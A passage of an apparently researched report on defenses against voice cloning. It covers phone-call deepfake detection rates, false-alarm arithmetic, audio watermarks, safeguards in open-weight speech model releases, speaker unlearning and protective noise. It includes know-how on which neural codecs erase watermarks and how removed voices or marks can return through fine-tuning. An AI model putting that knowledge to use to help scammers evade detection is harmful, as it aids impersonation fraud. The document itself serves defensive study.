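According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), successful detection often relies on traces above 8 kilohertz, which phone compression discards. In *SONAR* (2025), researchers removed more and more of the high frequencies from test clips, and their detector's equal error rate rose from about 6% towards 50%. The most extreme version kept only sound below 2 kilohertz. An ordinary landline carries sound up to about 3.4 kilohertz, so the detector's accuracy should fall less on a real call. Retraining on audio with the same narrow range restored most of the accuracy.

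Internet calls also alter speech by suppressing noise, cancelling echo and losing bits of sound. For *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent human and synthetic speech through seven call and chat services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded what arrived. A detector trained only on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.42% on such files and an average of 13.79% on the transmitted versions. Training it on matching pairs of original and transmitted speech lowered these rates to 4.84% and 6.77%. Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss if they know what kind of call to expect.

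In the most realistic test, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft (2025, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*) had 80 people make staged calls to call-center agents, some as honest customers and some as fraudsters with a synthetic voice. The callers used ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine speech, the best all-round detector caught 88.2% of the synthetic voices fed straight into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

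Delgado and colleagues found that detectors trained on the usual public data sets got much worse on the staged calls, and that adding speech that had passed through real phones helped more than using a larger network. After training on the full mix of data, a small detector with 3.6 million parameters caught 89.4% of the voices fed straight into the phone, slightly more than one with 318 million.

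Playing clones through a loudspeaker and re-recording them also made Selvarajan's detector less accurate. It caught 99.8% of one set of fakes as original files but only 57.6% as re-recordings. It still recognized nearly all the real speech as real.

Vendors describe phone performance more favorably. Selvarajan and colleagues conclude from ASVspoof 5, which includes phone formats, that their product catches clones on a mobile call as reliably as in a clean file. However, ASVspoof 5 uses audiobook readings and lacks the live conversations of Microsoft's test. An independent leaderboard by the company Podonos, which keeps the correct answers secret, also put the product first, with 99.93% accuracy, or about three errors in 4,524 clips. Podonos has released versions of those clips that imitate phone lines, but no results for them were out by November, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global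 Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). In an earlier outside test that Selvarajan and colleagues quote, the best of eight commercial detectors was right 89% of the time on audio that had circulated in 2024.

### A million calls

A detector's users must choose a threshold before they know which calls are fake. The ASVspoof 5 entry that ranked clips best scored them on the wrong scale for the competition's preset threshold, so it classified every clip the same way. Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling the scores with a simple formula.

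A detector with a low equal error rate can also perform poorly at the threshold a company needs. One detector that Delgado and colleagues trained had an equal error rate of 3.8% on ASVspoof 5 clips. But when they allowed it to wrongly flag just 1% of real speech, it missed 33.8% of the fakes.

Even 1% is a lot of false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose a phone company checks a million calls, and 1,000 of them use a clone. Its detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls. The company gets 900 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones, because 5% of 999,000 is 49,950. The chance that a flagged call really is a clone is

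900 / (900 + 49,950) ≈ 0.018

so more than 98% of the alarms are wrong. The table repeats the calculation with measured rates.

| Detector and test | Clones caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Selvarajan and colleagues, social media clips | 788 | 42,557 | 1.8% |
| Delgado and colleagues, voice played by loudspeaker | 763 | 9,990 | 7% |
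| Delgado and colleagues, voice fed into the phone | 882 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Selvarajan and colleagues, ASVspoof 5 | 999 | 1,598 | 38% |

Even if a detector performed as well on calls as the best product does on the standard benchmark, most of its alarms would be false. For half its alarms to be correct, a detector that catches 90% of clones would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of genuine calls.

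The same detector is much more useful on calls that are already suspicious. Suppose a bank checks only the 1,000 calls in which a customer asks for an unusual transfer, and 100 of these use a clone. The detector catches 90 clones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 genuine callers, so two-thirds of the flagged calls are clones. An unflagged call is only about 1% likely to be a clone, compared with 10% before the check. The bank also has time to follow up all 135 alarms by phoning each customer on the number it has on file, which takes about 11 hours at five minutes each. Following up the 50,850 alarms from the million calls would take more than 4,000 hours.

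Newsrooms and investigators are in a similar position because they usually examine a few recordings that somebody already doubts. The standard should be higher in court. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Speaker, Not Human* that forensic experts should use a detector's score only if someone has validated and calibrated it for conditions like those of the case. The small forensic tests on clones so far fall well short of that requirement.

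### People and detectors on the same clips

Detectors usually beat people when both judge the same recordings. In Müller and Choong's online game, a detector that the team had built also judged each clip. The detector was right 94.5% of the time, and the players 68.7%. If the detector's errors were spread evenly over real and fake clips, its d′ would be about 3.2, compared with 0.9 for the players.

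The detector did worst on fakes from token-by-token generators like Voxtral. It caught 83.7% of these, while the players caught 65.9%. It was right more than 99% of the time on four of the ten types of generator.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the players. The game more often showed fakes that had fooled many earlier players than obvious ones, so its clips were hard for people but not necessarily for software. Most of the clips came from public collections, and the detector's training data included public recordings. Müller and Choong do not say whether the clips and the training data overlapped. If they did, the detector had an advantage it would lose against a new generator.

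Earlier findings are mixed. Sun and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which people and detectors tended to fail on similar types of fakes. In a 2024 study, people recognized real speech more reliably than several standard detectors did and noticed some robotic-sounding fakes that the detectors missed.

If people and software make different mistakes, combining them should help. Müller and Choong suggest sending clips to a person when the detector's score is borderline. But in the areas where Selvarajan's detector was weakest, such as social media clips and edited recordings, it typically gave the fakes it missed scores of 0.04 or less, where 1 means certainly fake. A rule that sends only borderline scores to a person would let most of these fakes through.

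### How a watermark works

A well-known watermarking scheme is AudioSeal, from Meta. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes how it works:

1. One neural network takes the generated speech and computes a faint extra signal to match it.
2. The software adds this signal to the speech. The signal can carry a message of 16 bits (16 zeros or ones).
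3. A second network examines any recording, estimates whether the mark is present and where, and reads the message if there is one.

A 16-bit message has 65,536 possible values. That is enough to identify which company or model version made a clip, but too few for a service with millions of customers to give each one a different number.

The watermark signal is very weak. *NeuMark* (2026) measured the difference between marked and original speech at 26.8 decibels below the speech itself, so the speech is about 480 times as powerful as the difference. AudioSeal scored close to the maximum on a standard measure of sound quality.

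Watermark software can also produce false positives by finding a mark in a recording that has none. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports a 0% false-positive rate for AudioSeal under every condition tested, but how much a zero shows depends on the size of the test. If software finds no mark in 1,000 unmarked clips, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false positives in a million unmarked calls. Checking the message that the watermark carries can reduce this risk. If a company always uses the same 16-bit message, and the software reads random bits from unmarked clips, only about one false positive in 65,536 would match it.

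### Watermarks after compression

Ordinary compression leaves AudioSeal's mark intact. Neural codecs, the kind Voxtral uses, are a bigger problem because they keep what they need to reproduce the speech and can easily lose an inaudible signal. The table shows how often software still found the mark. WavMark is another published scheme, and the paper's own team designed DeltaMark.

| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
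|---|---|---|---|
| MP3, low bit rate | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| AAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First neural codec, lowest quality tested | 55% | 0% | 97% |
| First neural codec, highest quality tested | 91% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Second neural codec | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The message is more easily damaged than the mark itself. At the lowest quality setting of the first neural codec, the software found AudioSeal's mark in 55% of clips but recovered the whole message in 48%.

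DeltaMark survived the first codec better, but it had false-positive rates between 0.2% and 1.0%. At 1%, a company that checked a million calls would get about 10,000 false alarms, as many as from the Microsoft detector. Making a watermark more robust can also reduce sound quality. The NeuMark team tried two versions of its watermark, and the one that survived processing better altered the speech more.

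AudioSeal's developers trained it to withstand a list of changes, including MP3 compression, filtering, added noise and one neural codec. Outside results support its resistance to MP3, but it is only partly protected against processing that was not on the list. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), AudioSeal's mark survived one neural codec not used in its training and failed after four others. The researchers found the same pattern in watermarks they trained themselves, where the choice of training codec largely decided which other codecs the mark could survive. Like detectors, watermarks do best on the kinds of audio their developers anticipated.

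The researchers who ran the outside tests were proposing rival schemes, so the tests are not fully independent. Their results also conflict on WavMark, whose mark survived the first neural codec in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* but vanished completely in the table above. The teams may have used different quality settings, which made a large difference for AudioSeal. Both teams still found that some neural codecs erase AudioSeal's mark entirely.

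### What a missing mark means

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a recording is synthetic, but a missing one is only weak evidence that it is real, because many generators add no mark. Suppose that one clone in five comes from a service that marks its speech, and that the mark survives in 90% of those. Software would then find a mark in 18% of all clones and none in the other 82%. If it also wrongly found one in 0.1% of real recordings, it would find marks 180 times as often in clones as in real recordings.

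A mark is then 180 times as probable in a clone as in a real recording. If a recording has a 10% chance of being a clone, finding a mark raises that chance to about 95%. Finding none lowers it only to about 8%, and even that small drop depends on scammers choosing their tools at random. A scammer who knows about watermarks will use a generator without one, or run an open-weight model and skip the marking step. If all scammers did this, finding no mark would leave the chance at 10%.

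A detected watermark means only that the audio went through the marking software. It does not show wrongdoing, since a dubbing studio's legitimate clones may carry one too. AudioSeal's code is public, so someone could also add a mark to a genuine recording to discredit it. A speech service could help settle such a case if it kept records of what it generated and could check the clip against them.

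## Open-weight releases: which safeguards stay with the model

After an open-weight release, people use the model on their own machines, and which safeguards survive depends on where each one runs.

| Where the safeguard runs | Examples | After someone downloads the model |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's server | Consent check, similarity limit, payment records | Gone |
| Code published beside the model | Watermarking step, spoken disclaimer | Optional |
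| The model's weights | A missing component, or a restriction added in training | Remains until someone alters the model |
| The original recording | A signal that a speaker adds before posting a clip, meant to spoil clones | Unaffected, but absent from older clips |
| The person who receives the call | Family codeword, calling back on a known number | Unaffected |

Server-side safeguards disappear on download because they are separate software that was never part of the model.

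Some safeguards are included in the code released with a model, but anyone who downloads that code can edit it to skip a step such as watermarking. Watermarking by default still matters because many people never change the setting, so the mark ends up on audio from honest users and careless scammers. The French laboratory Kyutai nevertheless released its 2025 speech model without a watermark. On the model card, Kyutai explains that "watermarking can easily be deactivated for open source models" and that neural compression removed every existing watermark in its early experiments.

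A restriction in a model's weights is harder to remove than one in its code, because users can't disable it by deleting a line. Further training may still undo it, unless the developer has left out a component that the model needs for cloning.

### VibeVoice: withdrawn code and surviving copies

Microsoft published VibeVoice-TTS on 25 August 2025. The model generates conversations of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reports that every file was to include a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark. Microsoft also banned impersonation and live voice conversion during calls.

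Microsoft removed the code eleven days later. In the log in its *VibeVoice* (2025), the company explained that it had found "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not describe them or say how many there were. It first wrote that it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The current notice omits that condition, which no company could meet for software on other people's computers.

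The withdrawal removed little from circulation. Volunteers had a backup of the code online within a day. Microsoft still links to the weights of the smaller version, and its *VibeVoice* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows about 35,000 downloads for that version. Eric Bezzam contributed *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which repackages the larger version in a standard format. The American company Zyphra included the larger version in a benchmark in November 2026, 14 months after Microsoft took the code down.

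Microsoft changed its approach in December 2025 with its next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime. According to the model card, *VibeVoice*, the company removed the component that encodes voices "to avoid users creating embedding on their own". The Realtime model has had 649,000 downloads, more than 18 times as many as the older one. Plenty of people evidently want a speech model that cannot clone voices, though the Realtime model is also smaller and faster, so its downloads don't prove that users have no interest in cloning.

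### Leaving out the voice encoder

Kyutai and Mistral have both withheld the voice encoder from open-weight releases. Encoding a voice and generating speech are separate steps, so a developer can publish the generator with a set of encoded voices but without the encoder, and everything except cloning still works.

Kyutai released its speech model in July 2025 without the encoder, offering hundreds of ready-made voices from research collections instead (Kyutai, 2025).

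Mistral's Voxtral TTS followed in March 2026. The system in Mistral's paper can clone voices, but the downloadable version speaks only in 20 preset ones. It lacks the encoder, although VentureBeat (2026) reported that Mistral was "releasing the full model weights". vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide from the makers of software for running AI models, warns that any attempt to supply a recording will fail. Mistral may have left the encoder out to protect its revenue, since its own *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* sends anyone who wants a custom voice to the company's platform and gives no safety reason.

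Withholding the encoder is a stronger safeguard than adding a watermarking step. Users can't restore a missing encoder by changing a setting, so they would have to build a replacement, which takes skill, data and computing power. Withholding the encoder would not stop a scammer who uses a preset voice, for instance to pose as a bank employee.

The restriction also burdens legitimate users. Anyone who wants a new voice for the Kyutai model can donate a recording. Under Kyutai's *Privacy Policy*, the laboratory may use the recording and its encoded form in models and data that it makes public, and may keep them for up to 15 years unless the donor withdraws consent. A woman losing her speech to illness could get her own voice this way only by letting everyone else use it, which protects her less than a private clone would.

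Researchers who build detectors also need cloned samples from current systems. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) gives a price of $16 per million characters, so they can buy Voxtral samples at modest cost.

Withholding an encoder protects people only while there is no substitute, and Kyutai's had substitutes from the start. In a comparison Kyutai published alongside its 2025 release, its model scored 77.1 out of 100 for similarity to the reference voice. Two models that were free to download, Sesame's CSM and Resemble AI's Chatterbox, scored 82.5 and 70.3. Kyutai's model followed the script more accurately, with a word error rate of 2.8% against about 5.5% for each of the others. Kyutai therefore withheld a more reliable way to clone voices when less reliable ones were already public. It also released a smaller English research model that can clone voices, somewhat less faithfully.

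In January 2026 Kyutai released Pocket TTS, a 100-million-parameter model that runs on an ordinary laptop processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, users who run it locally can "clone the voice from any audio sample". Kyutai had restricted its own cloning technology for about six months before this release, and the page does not explain the change.

### Gates on the download

According to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* card, anyone downloading the version with voice cloning must share their contact details and accept terms that forbid "voice impersonation or cloning without explicit and lawful consent". Kyutai also offers a version without cloning that can be downloaded without these steps.

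The gate conflicts with the licence, which lets anyone redistribute the model as long as they credit Kyutai. A project called OpenEnsemble has done so, and its *pocket-tts* repeats the ban on cloning without consent but does not ask for contact details. Kyutai knows only who downloaded the model from its own page.

Genpio, which sells synthetic speech in more than 85 languages, controls access more strictly. Its staff review each request for the weights by hand and approve only people and organisations whose public profile shows who they are and what they intend to build. Genpio can revoke access, and approval does not include commercial use.

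Unlike a form that accepts any email address, a reviewer can turn away anonymous applicants. But once an applicant has the files, Genpio's ban on cloning a voice without permission is only a written rule. Revoking access prevents further downloads but doesn't delete the copy on the applicant's disk. Few people have gone through the process. Hugging Face counted four downloads in a month, compared with about 87,000 for Voxtral and 151,000 for Kyutai's 2025 model.

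Genpio's gate also covers only Genpio's weights. The company adopted the design of OmniVoice, which other developers had published under a permissive licence. In Zyphra's tests, OmniVoice's clones were closer to the reference voices than those of Zyphra's own newest model.

### Chatterbox and its default watermark

Resemble AI published a new version of Chatterbox in June 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use. The model can clone voices in 25 languages and dialects. According to *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* (Jin, 2026), the open code adds the company's PerTh watermark by default as the last step of generating speech. Anyone can check a file for the watermark with free software.

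The watermark is not on by default in every edition of Chatterbox. Companies that run the model through a package from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which Resemble AI recommends for large deployments, must ask for a key if they want the watermark.

Jin acknowledges that the watermark shows a clip came from Chatterbox, but not which version or customer made it. Jin adds that Resemble AI had not published systematic tests of deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

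Two months later the company left the voice-generation business. Ahmed (2026), in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection*, writes that it will take no new customers for paid voice generation but will leave its open models up. The paid service, which made customers record speech on the spot before cloning in the Consumer Reports audit, is therefore closed to newcomers, while Chatterbox remains free to download and its watermark optional. Resemble AI has also stopped updating the public code, so it is unlikely to fix any weakness found in the watermark there.

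### ZONOS2 and ZONOS3-Mini

Zyphra announced its voice-cloning model *ZONOS2* in June 2026 and offers the weights and code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Neither the announcement nor the accompanying paper mentions any safeguards, such as a consent check, a watermark or a similarity limit.

Zyphra's announcement has sample clips in seven voices, including those of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and David Attenborough, with the same lines from rival systems for comparison. ElevenLabs' version appears for every voice except Trump's and Obama's. Zyphra gives no reason, but ElevenLabs' blocklist of political figures would produce this gap. Cartesia also sells cloning as a hosted service, and its clips appear in both the Trump and Obama comparisons, so server-side protection depends on the company choosing to provide it.

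In November 2026 Zyphra released a much smaller successor, described in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute et al., 2026). It generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, and a version runs in a web browser, whereas Voxtral needs a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Zyphra also published the training code, which makes the model easier for others to adapt, and again mentions no safeguard.

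### Open and closed cloning in late 2026

Downloadable models now clone voices about as closely as the leading paid services. The most recent comparison is Zyphra's own and uses recordings in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. A similarity score of 100 is a perfect match, and the error rate is the percentage of words that transcription software gets wrong. "Clean" recordings are read speech, and "rough" ones come from uncontrolled settings.

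| System | Similarity, clean | Similarity, rough | Word errors, clean | Word errors, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 (closed) | 85.0 | 76.4 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| ElevenLabs v4 (closed) | 82.9 | – | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Inworld TTS 2 (closed) | 71.5 | 61.4 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| ZONOS3-Mini (open) | 83.1 | 77.5 | 2.6% | 5.0% |

The open model is ahead of two of the three closed ones on clean recordings and slightly ahead of Cartesia on rough ones. Its lead on rough recordings is doubtful, because Clark and colleagues used the same similarity software to score the model's attempts in the final stage of training and to grade it afterwards. Across all the languages they tested, that stage raised the model's score on rough recordings by 3.3 points, three times its lead over Cartesia.

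The scores are also now so high that they are a poor guide to which clones would fool a listener. On the full benchmark, real recordings of the same speaker average 73.8, and ZONOS3-Mini's clones average 81.2. The clones probably score higher because they copy one particular recording, without a real speaker's natural variation.

The closed systems still get fewer words wrong when the reference is rough, as a scammer's sample may well be, but the gap in similarity seems to have narrowed during the year. In June, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) used clean recordings in *ZONOS2 Technical Report*, and an earlier Cartesia model beat every downloadable one in all 11 tests, by 0.3 to 5.1 points. The two benchmarks differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. Zyphra did not ask people in either benchmark to judge whether the clones sounded like the speaker.

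### The case for open release

In *Beta Release of Zonos-v0.1*, Zyphra predicted that releasing such models openly would "significantly advance" text-to-speech research. Some evidence supports this. Zyphra built ZONOS2 around a speaker encoder that Alibaba's Qwen team had published, and Roegner and colleagues used the first Zonos to test whether clones could get past forensic software.

Mistral appeals to businesses that want to "own their voice AI stack". VentureBeat writes that with closed rivals, "enterprises rent the voice, they don't own it". Resemble AI's exit shows the risk of renting, because new customers can no longer buy its voices, but anyone can still run Chatterbox.

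Language coverage is another reason. The heaviest single-language users of the previous Chatterbox worked in Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese and Latin American Spanish, according to Jin, and Resemble AI trained special models for them. Genpio used public recordings of Twi, Hausa, Lingala and Yoruba, and limited the share of training given to English and Mandarin. But openness does not make up for missing data. In Resemble AI's own test of the new Chatterbox, transcription software got 71% of characters wrong in Korean and 75% in Vietnamese.

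The accessibility argument covers two different needs. PYMNTS mentions turning textbooks into audio with several narrators for people who learn better by listening, which preset voices can do. People who have lost their speech need a clone of their own voice, and with an open model they or their families can make one from old recordings without having to pass a spoken consent check.

Running a model locally also protects privacy. A hosted service receives a recording of the user's voice and every sentence they have it speak, which could include conversations with a doctor if they rely on the clone to talk. With a model on their own laptop, neither the recording nor the text has to leave the device.

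A developer can argue that one more release adds little when so many cloning models are already public. That is hard to dispute in the case of determined scammers. But releases differ in how much equipment and skill they require, and a cloner that runs on a phone reaches people who would never have set up a graphics card. Every developer can make the same argument, so a long series of releases can make cloning far easier even if no single one seems to matter much.

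### The case against

Microsoft still warns users of VibeVoice that convincing synthetic speech can be used for "impersonation, fraud, or spreading disinformation". Kyutai held back its encoder in 2025 "to prevent abuse". Ahmed recalls that he and his co-founder had "a sneaking suspicion" early on that better voices would attract more malicious use. All three organisations have nevertheless left downloadable speech models online.

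An open-weight release is hard to reverse. Speechify could switch off its weak consent route for every customer within ten days. Microsoft reacted to misuse of VibeVoice about as quickly, but people could still get the model a year later.

Much of the case for openness does not depend on publishing a voice encoder. Without one, developers can still study speech generation, serve neglected languages and run their own voice agents, using preset voices or voices that the model's maker encodes after checking consent. But people who are losing their speech need the encoder to clone their voices privately, and some research on detecting clones needs it too. If every maker withheld its encoder, these users would lose the most, and scammers would have far fewer tools. Because capable encoders are already public, a maker that withholds one now still imposes that loss but prevents much less misuse.

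### Counting misuse

Release histories don't show how much misuse came from a particular model. Microsoft is the only one of these makers to report finding misuse of a specific release, VibeVoice, but other models may have been misused more. A model on a private computer can run without sending its maker any data, so a company that hears of no misuse may not have looked for it.

Download counts are a poor measure of misuse. One person can make thousands of scam clips from a single download, while an automated system may download the same files every day without cloning anyone's voice. Hugging Face shows no download count for OpenEnsemble's copy of Pocket TTS, and the 17 million downloads that Ahmed reports are the combined total for all of Resemble AI's open models.

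A default watermark can help investigators estimate the minimum share of scam recordings that a model produced. If they found the Chatterbox watermark in 50 of 1,000 scam recordings, and false detections were rare, at least about 5% of the recordings came from Chatterbox. The true share could be far higher, since some users may have left out the watermarking step and compression may have removed the mark from other recordings. ZONOS2 has no comparable watermark, so the same search would find none of its recordings, however many there were.

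Comparing fraud reports from before and after 5 September 2025 would not isolate VibeVoice's effect, because copies stayed online and scammers could switch to another model without victims noticing.

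## Experiments on protections meant to outlast release

A downloaded model comes without the checks that ran on its maker's server. Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights by training models to stop reproducing chosen voices or to watermark everything they generate. They have also tried adding noise to recordings to disrupt cloning.

None of this changes a model that people have already downloaded, such as ZONOS2. Noise in a recording could still spoil a clone made with such a model, because the noise alters the model's input.

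### Removing chosen voices from a model

Speaker unlearning means altering a model so that it no longer reproduces particular people's voices. Leaving those people out of the training data is not enough. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of VoiceBox, a speech model designed at Meta, on about 7,000 speakers. When they retrained it from scratch without ten of the speakers, the similarity score between those ten and their clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because the model can clone people it has never trained on.

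The team's own method works in three steps:

1. The original model reads a text without any reference recording, which makes it speak in a random voice that differs each time.
2. A copy of the model gets the same text plus a recording of a person on the removal list. Engineers train the copy to produce the random voice instead of that person's.
3. About 80% of the training examples come from other speakers and reward normal cloning, so that the copy keeps that ability.

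| Measure | Before | After removing ten voices |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score, removed voices | 0.708 | 0.169 |
| Similarity score, other voices | 0.649 | 0.631 |
| Word errors, other voices | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Listeners' similarity rating, removed voices (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 1.28 |

Real recordings of two different people averaged 0.09 on the same scale, and a quarter of such pairs scored above 0.17, so the altered model's output resembled the removed speakers about as much as a stranger's voice would. The method also worked for a speaker outside the training data, whose score fell from 0.678 to 0.186. This matters because most people who might ask for removal are not in any training set. Scores for people who sounded like someone on the list barely changed, falling from 0.637 to 0.622. Sparing similar voices would be harder with a blocklist that uses a similarity threshold, although the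 list here had only ten names.

### Whether removed voices stay removed

Kim and colleagues (2025) also tried to bring the voices back by training the altered model on the ten speakers again. With 15 minutes of speech per person, the similarity score rose to 0.735, slightly above where it started, but the model then cloned other people badly (0.303). The team argues that this is not true recovery, because an attacker could get the same result by training any other speech model on that much audio. That is a fair point about what the attacker gains, but someone who wants one person's voice will not mind that the model clones others badly. With one minute per person, the voices did not return (0.162). This is encouraging because scammers often have only a short sample, but the result comes from a single training recipe.

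A later experiment showed that removal can fail without an attacker. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the 2025 method to one speaker after another, as a company would if requests arrived over several months. The first speaker's score dropped from 0.721 to 0.164, then rose to 0.612 after the team removed a second speaker. The part of the training that preserves normal cloning had also restored the ability to clone the first speaker, without using any recordings of that person. Someone who adapts a downloaded model for an innocent purpose might therefore accidentally undo a removal.

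A company could avoid this by repeating the removal for everyone on the list with each new request. By the third request, that took 87.5 hours on two data-center processors. It also requires the company to keep recordings of people who asked it to delete their data.

Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a method for removing voices that takes 3.5 hours per request and needs no old recordings. It changes only the 30% of parameters that matter most for the voice being removed and least for everything else, and it blocks changes in the directions that earlier removals used. After five requests, all five removed voices scored below 0.2, but the average score for other voices had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527. The team counts anything below 0.46 as a failure, because real recordings of one person seldom score lower, so five removals used up nearly two-thirds of the margin. The team assumed an honest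 provider and did not test whether people with the weights could reverse the removals.

Longer lists of voices to remove are also a problem. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) removed 1, 15 and 100 voices from StyleTTS2, a downloadable model. They scored the speech with a different embedding model. On its scale, the unaltered StyleTTS2 scored 0.87 or 0.88 for everyone, while speech in another person's voice scored 0.63. The table shows the method that best separated retained voices from removed ones, among those that left speech quality largely intact. Its last column gives the chance that a random clip of a retained voice scores higher than a random clip of a removed one; 50% means the removal made no difference.

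| Voices removed | Similarity, retained voices | Similarity, removed voices | Chance that the retained voice scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 79% |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 57% |

A harsher version lowered the score for a single removed voice to 0.48, but word errors in speech generated from that person's recordings rose from 2.7% to 7.9%. With 100 voices, even this version left a gap of only 0.06. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices on a long list sit close together, so training the model away from one pushes it towards another.

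The 2025 method also did much worse on a different model. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, applied it to the open-source model F5-TTS using the original code. After 430 hours of training, the similarity score for removed voices fell from 0.657 to 0.510, a drop of 22%, compared with 76% on VoiceBox. The score for other voices also fell, from 0.678 to 0.549. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method and measured similarity with different software, so the two drops are only roughly comparable.

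The competing method needs no training. It compares the model's internal signals for the protected person with the average for other speakers, then subtracts part of the difference as the model generates speech. One clip of the person is enough. The scores fell to 0.477 for speakers in the training data and 0.488 for others. A company running the model on its own server could easily add this alongside a blocklist, but anyone running the model at home could leave the subtraction out, just as they can skip a watermarking step.

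Speaker unlearning protects only the people on a list, and the developer needs recordings of each of them. On a hosted service, it only has to withstand customers who cannot access the weights. After an open-weight release, it must also withstand people who try to restore a removed voice, and the evidence on whether it can is mainly the one-minute result.

### Marks in the weights

Watermarks could cover everyone if they were not added in a separate step that users can skip. With *OpenMarkX* (2025), a platform for marking the output of open text models, the model's owner therefore trains the watermark into the weights before release.

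Text models show how such a mark works and how it fails. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly prefers words from the favored half. Someone with the key can then count the favored words. Unmarked text should contain about 50%, so for n words, of which k are favored, the evidence for a mark is

z = (k − n/2) / √(n/4)

If a 400-word text has 240 favored words, z is (240 − 200)/10, or 4. Chance would produce a score this high in about one in 30,000 texts. To move the mark into the weights, developers train the model to imitate marked text until it prefers the same words without the key.

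Further training can erase this preference. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a mark trained into Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary web text. A mark can therefore be lost even when nobody is trying to remove it. In the example above, if the share of favored words fell from 60% to 52%, z would be 0.8, and about one unmarked text in five scores at least that high.

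Newer watermarks survive fine-tuning longer. The one in *MarkTune* (2025) was still often detectable after 1,500 steps, when two earlier ones had faded much further. It started out stronger and faded no faster than they did, but it still weakened with training, so a longer run might erase it too. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds its watermark into the model's last layer, which scores each possible next word. It reports better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier methods but leaves further improvement to future work.

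These results may not carry over to speech. A model like Voxtral also picks tokens from a fixed list, so a developer could train a similar preference into it. But a text detector works from the exact words the model chose, while a speech detector would have to recover the tokens from audio, which a phone line or neural codec may have altered. Errors in that step would probably weaken the watermark even if nobody fine-tuned the model.

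*TTS-Guard* (2026) addresses a related problem, proving that somebody copied a speech model. The owner sends specially altered recordings to a suspect system and checks whether it responds as the owner's model would. Across five speech systems, this succeeded 96.4% of the time, with 5.8% false positives, and it kept working after six kinds of modification to the model. If those rates apply to whole models, and five out of 100 suspect systems are copies, the owner would correctly accuse about five and wrongly accuse another five or six. The test identifies a model, so it cannot show a scam victim whether a particular recording is synthetic.

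A mark in a model's weights would cover anyone whose voice the model clones, without a list of protected voices or any action by the speakers, but it would help only after a clone exists. To catch careless scammers, the mark needs to survive only ordinary fine-tuning, such as adding a language or an accent. A determined scammer has little reason to remove it because he can use a model without one.

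### Noise in a person's own recordings

People can also try to alter a recording before they post it, so that software trained on it learns the wrong voice. In *SpeechShield*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) first tested three earlier protections of this kind. Ordinary noise-removal software stripped all three, and a cloning system then produced speech that resembled the speaker. The researchers concluded that the noise these protections added had too little to do with the parts of the sound that make a voice recognizable.

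SpeechShield puts its noise into the harmonics, the regularly spaced frequencies that give a voice its character, and into the gaps between them, so that software that removes the noise is likely to damage the voice too. To save time, the system first learns a general pattern of noise for the speaker and then adjusts it to each recording. Protecting a clip on a data-center processor took about half as long as the clip lasts.

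SpeechShield's main experiment trained five speech systems on recordings protected with its noise, which had been developed using one of the five. The other four tested whether the noise worked on systems it wasn't designed for. The clones' similarity to the real speaker averaged 0.09, compared with 0.44 with plain random noise. The four other systems scored between 0.02 and 0.15, so the protection carried over, although two of them are close relatives of the one used in development. Most of the cloned speech was also unintelligible, and transcription software got 97% of the words wrong.

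The team then cleaned the protected recordings with five more advanced programs before training one of the systems on them. The table gives the results for the program that helped the cloner most.

| Protection on the recording | Similarity of the clone after cleaning | Words wrong in the clone's speech |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechShield | 0.27 | 71% |
| SafeSpeech (2025) | 0.39 | 45% |
| AntiFake (2023) | 0.51 | 25% |

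The designers ran these tests themselves, comparing their product with its rivals. Separately, *De-AntiFake* (2025) reports a cleaning method that outperformed existing ones on protected recordings, and leaves the design of sturdier protection to future work.

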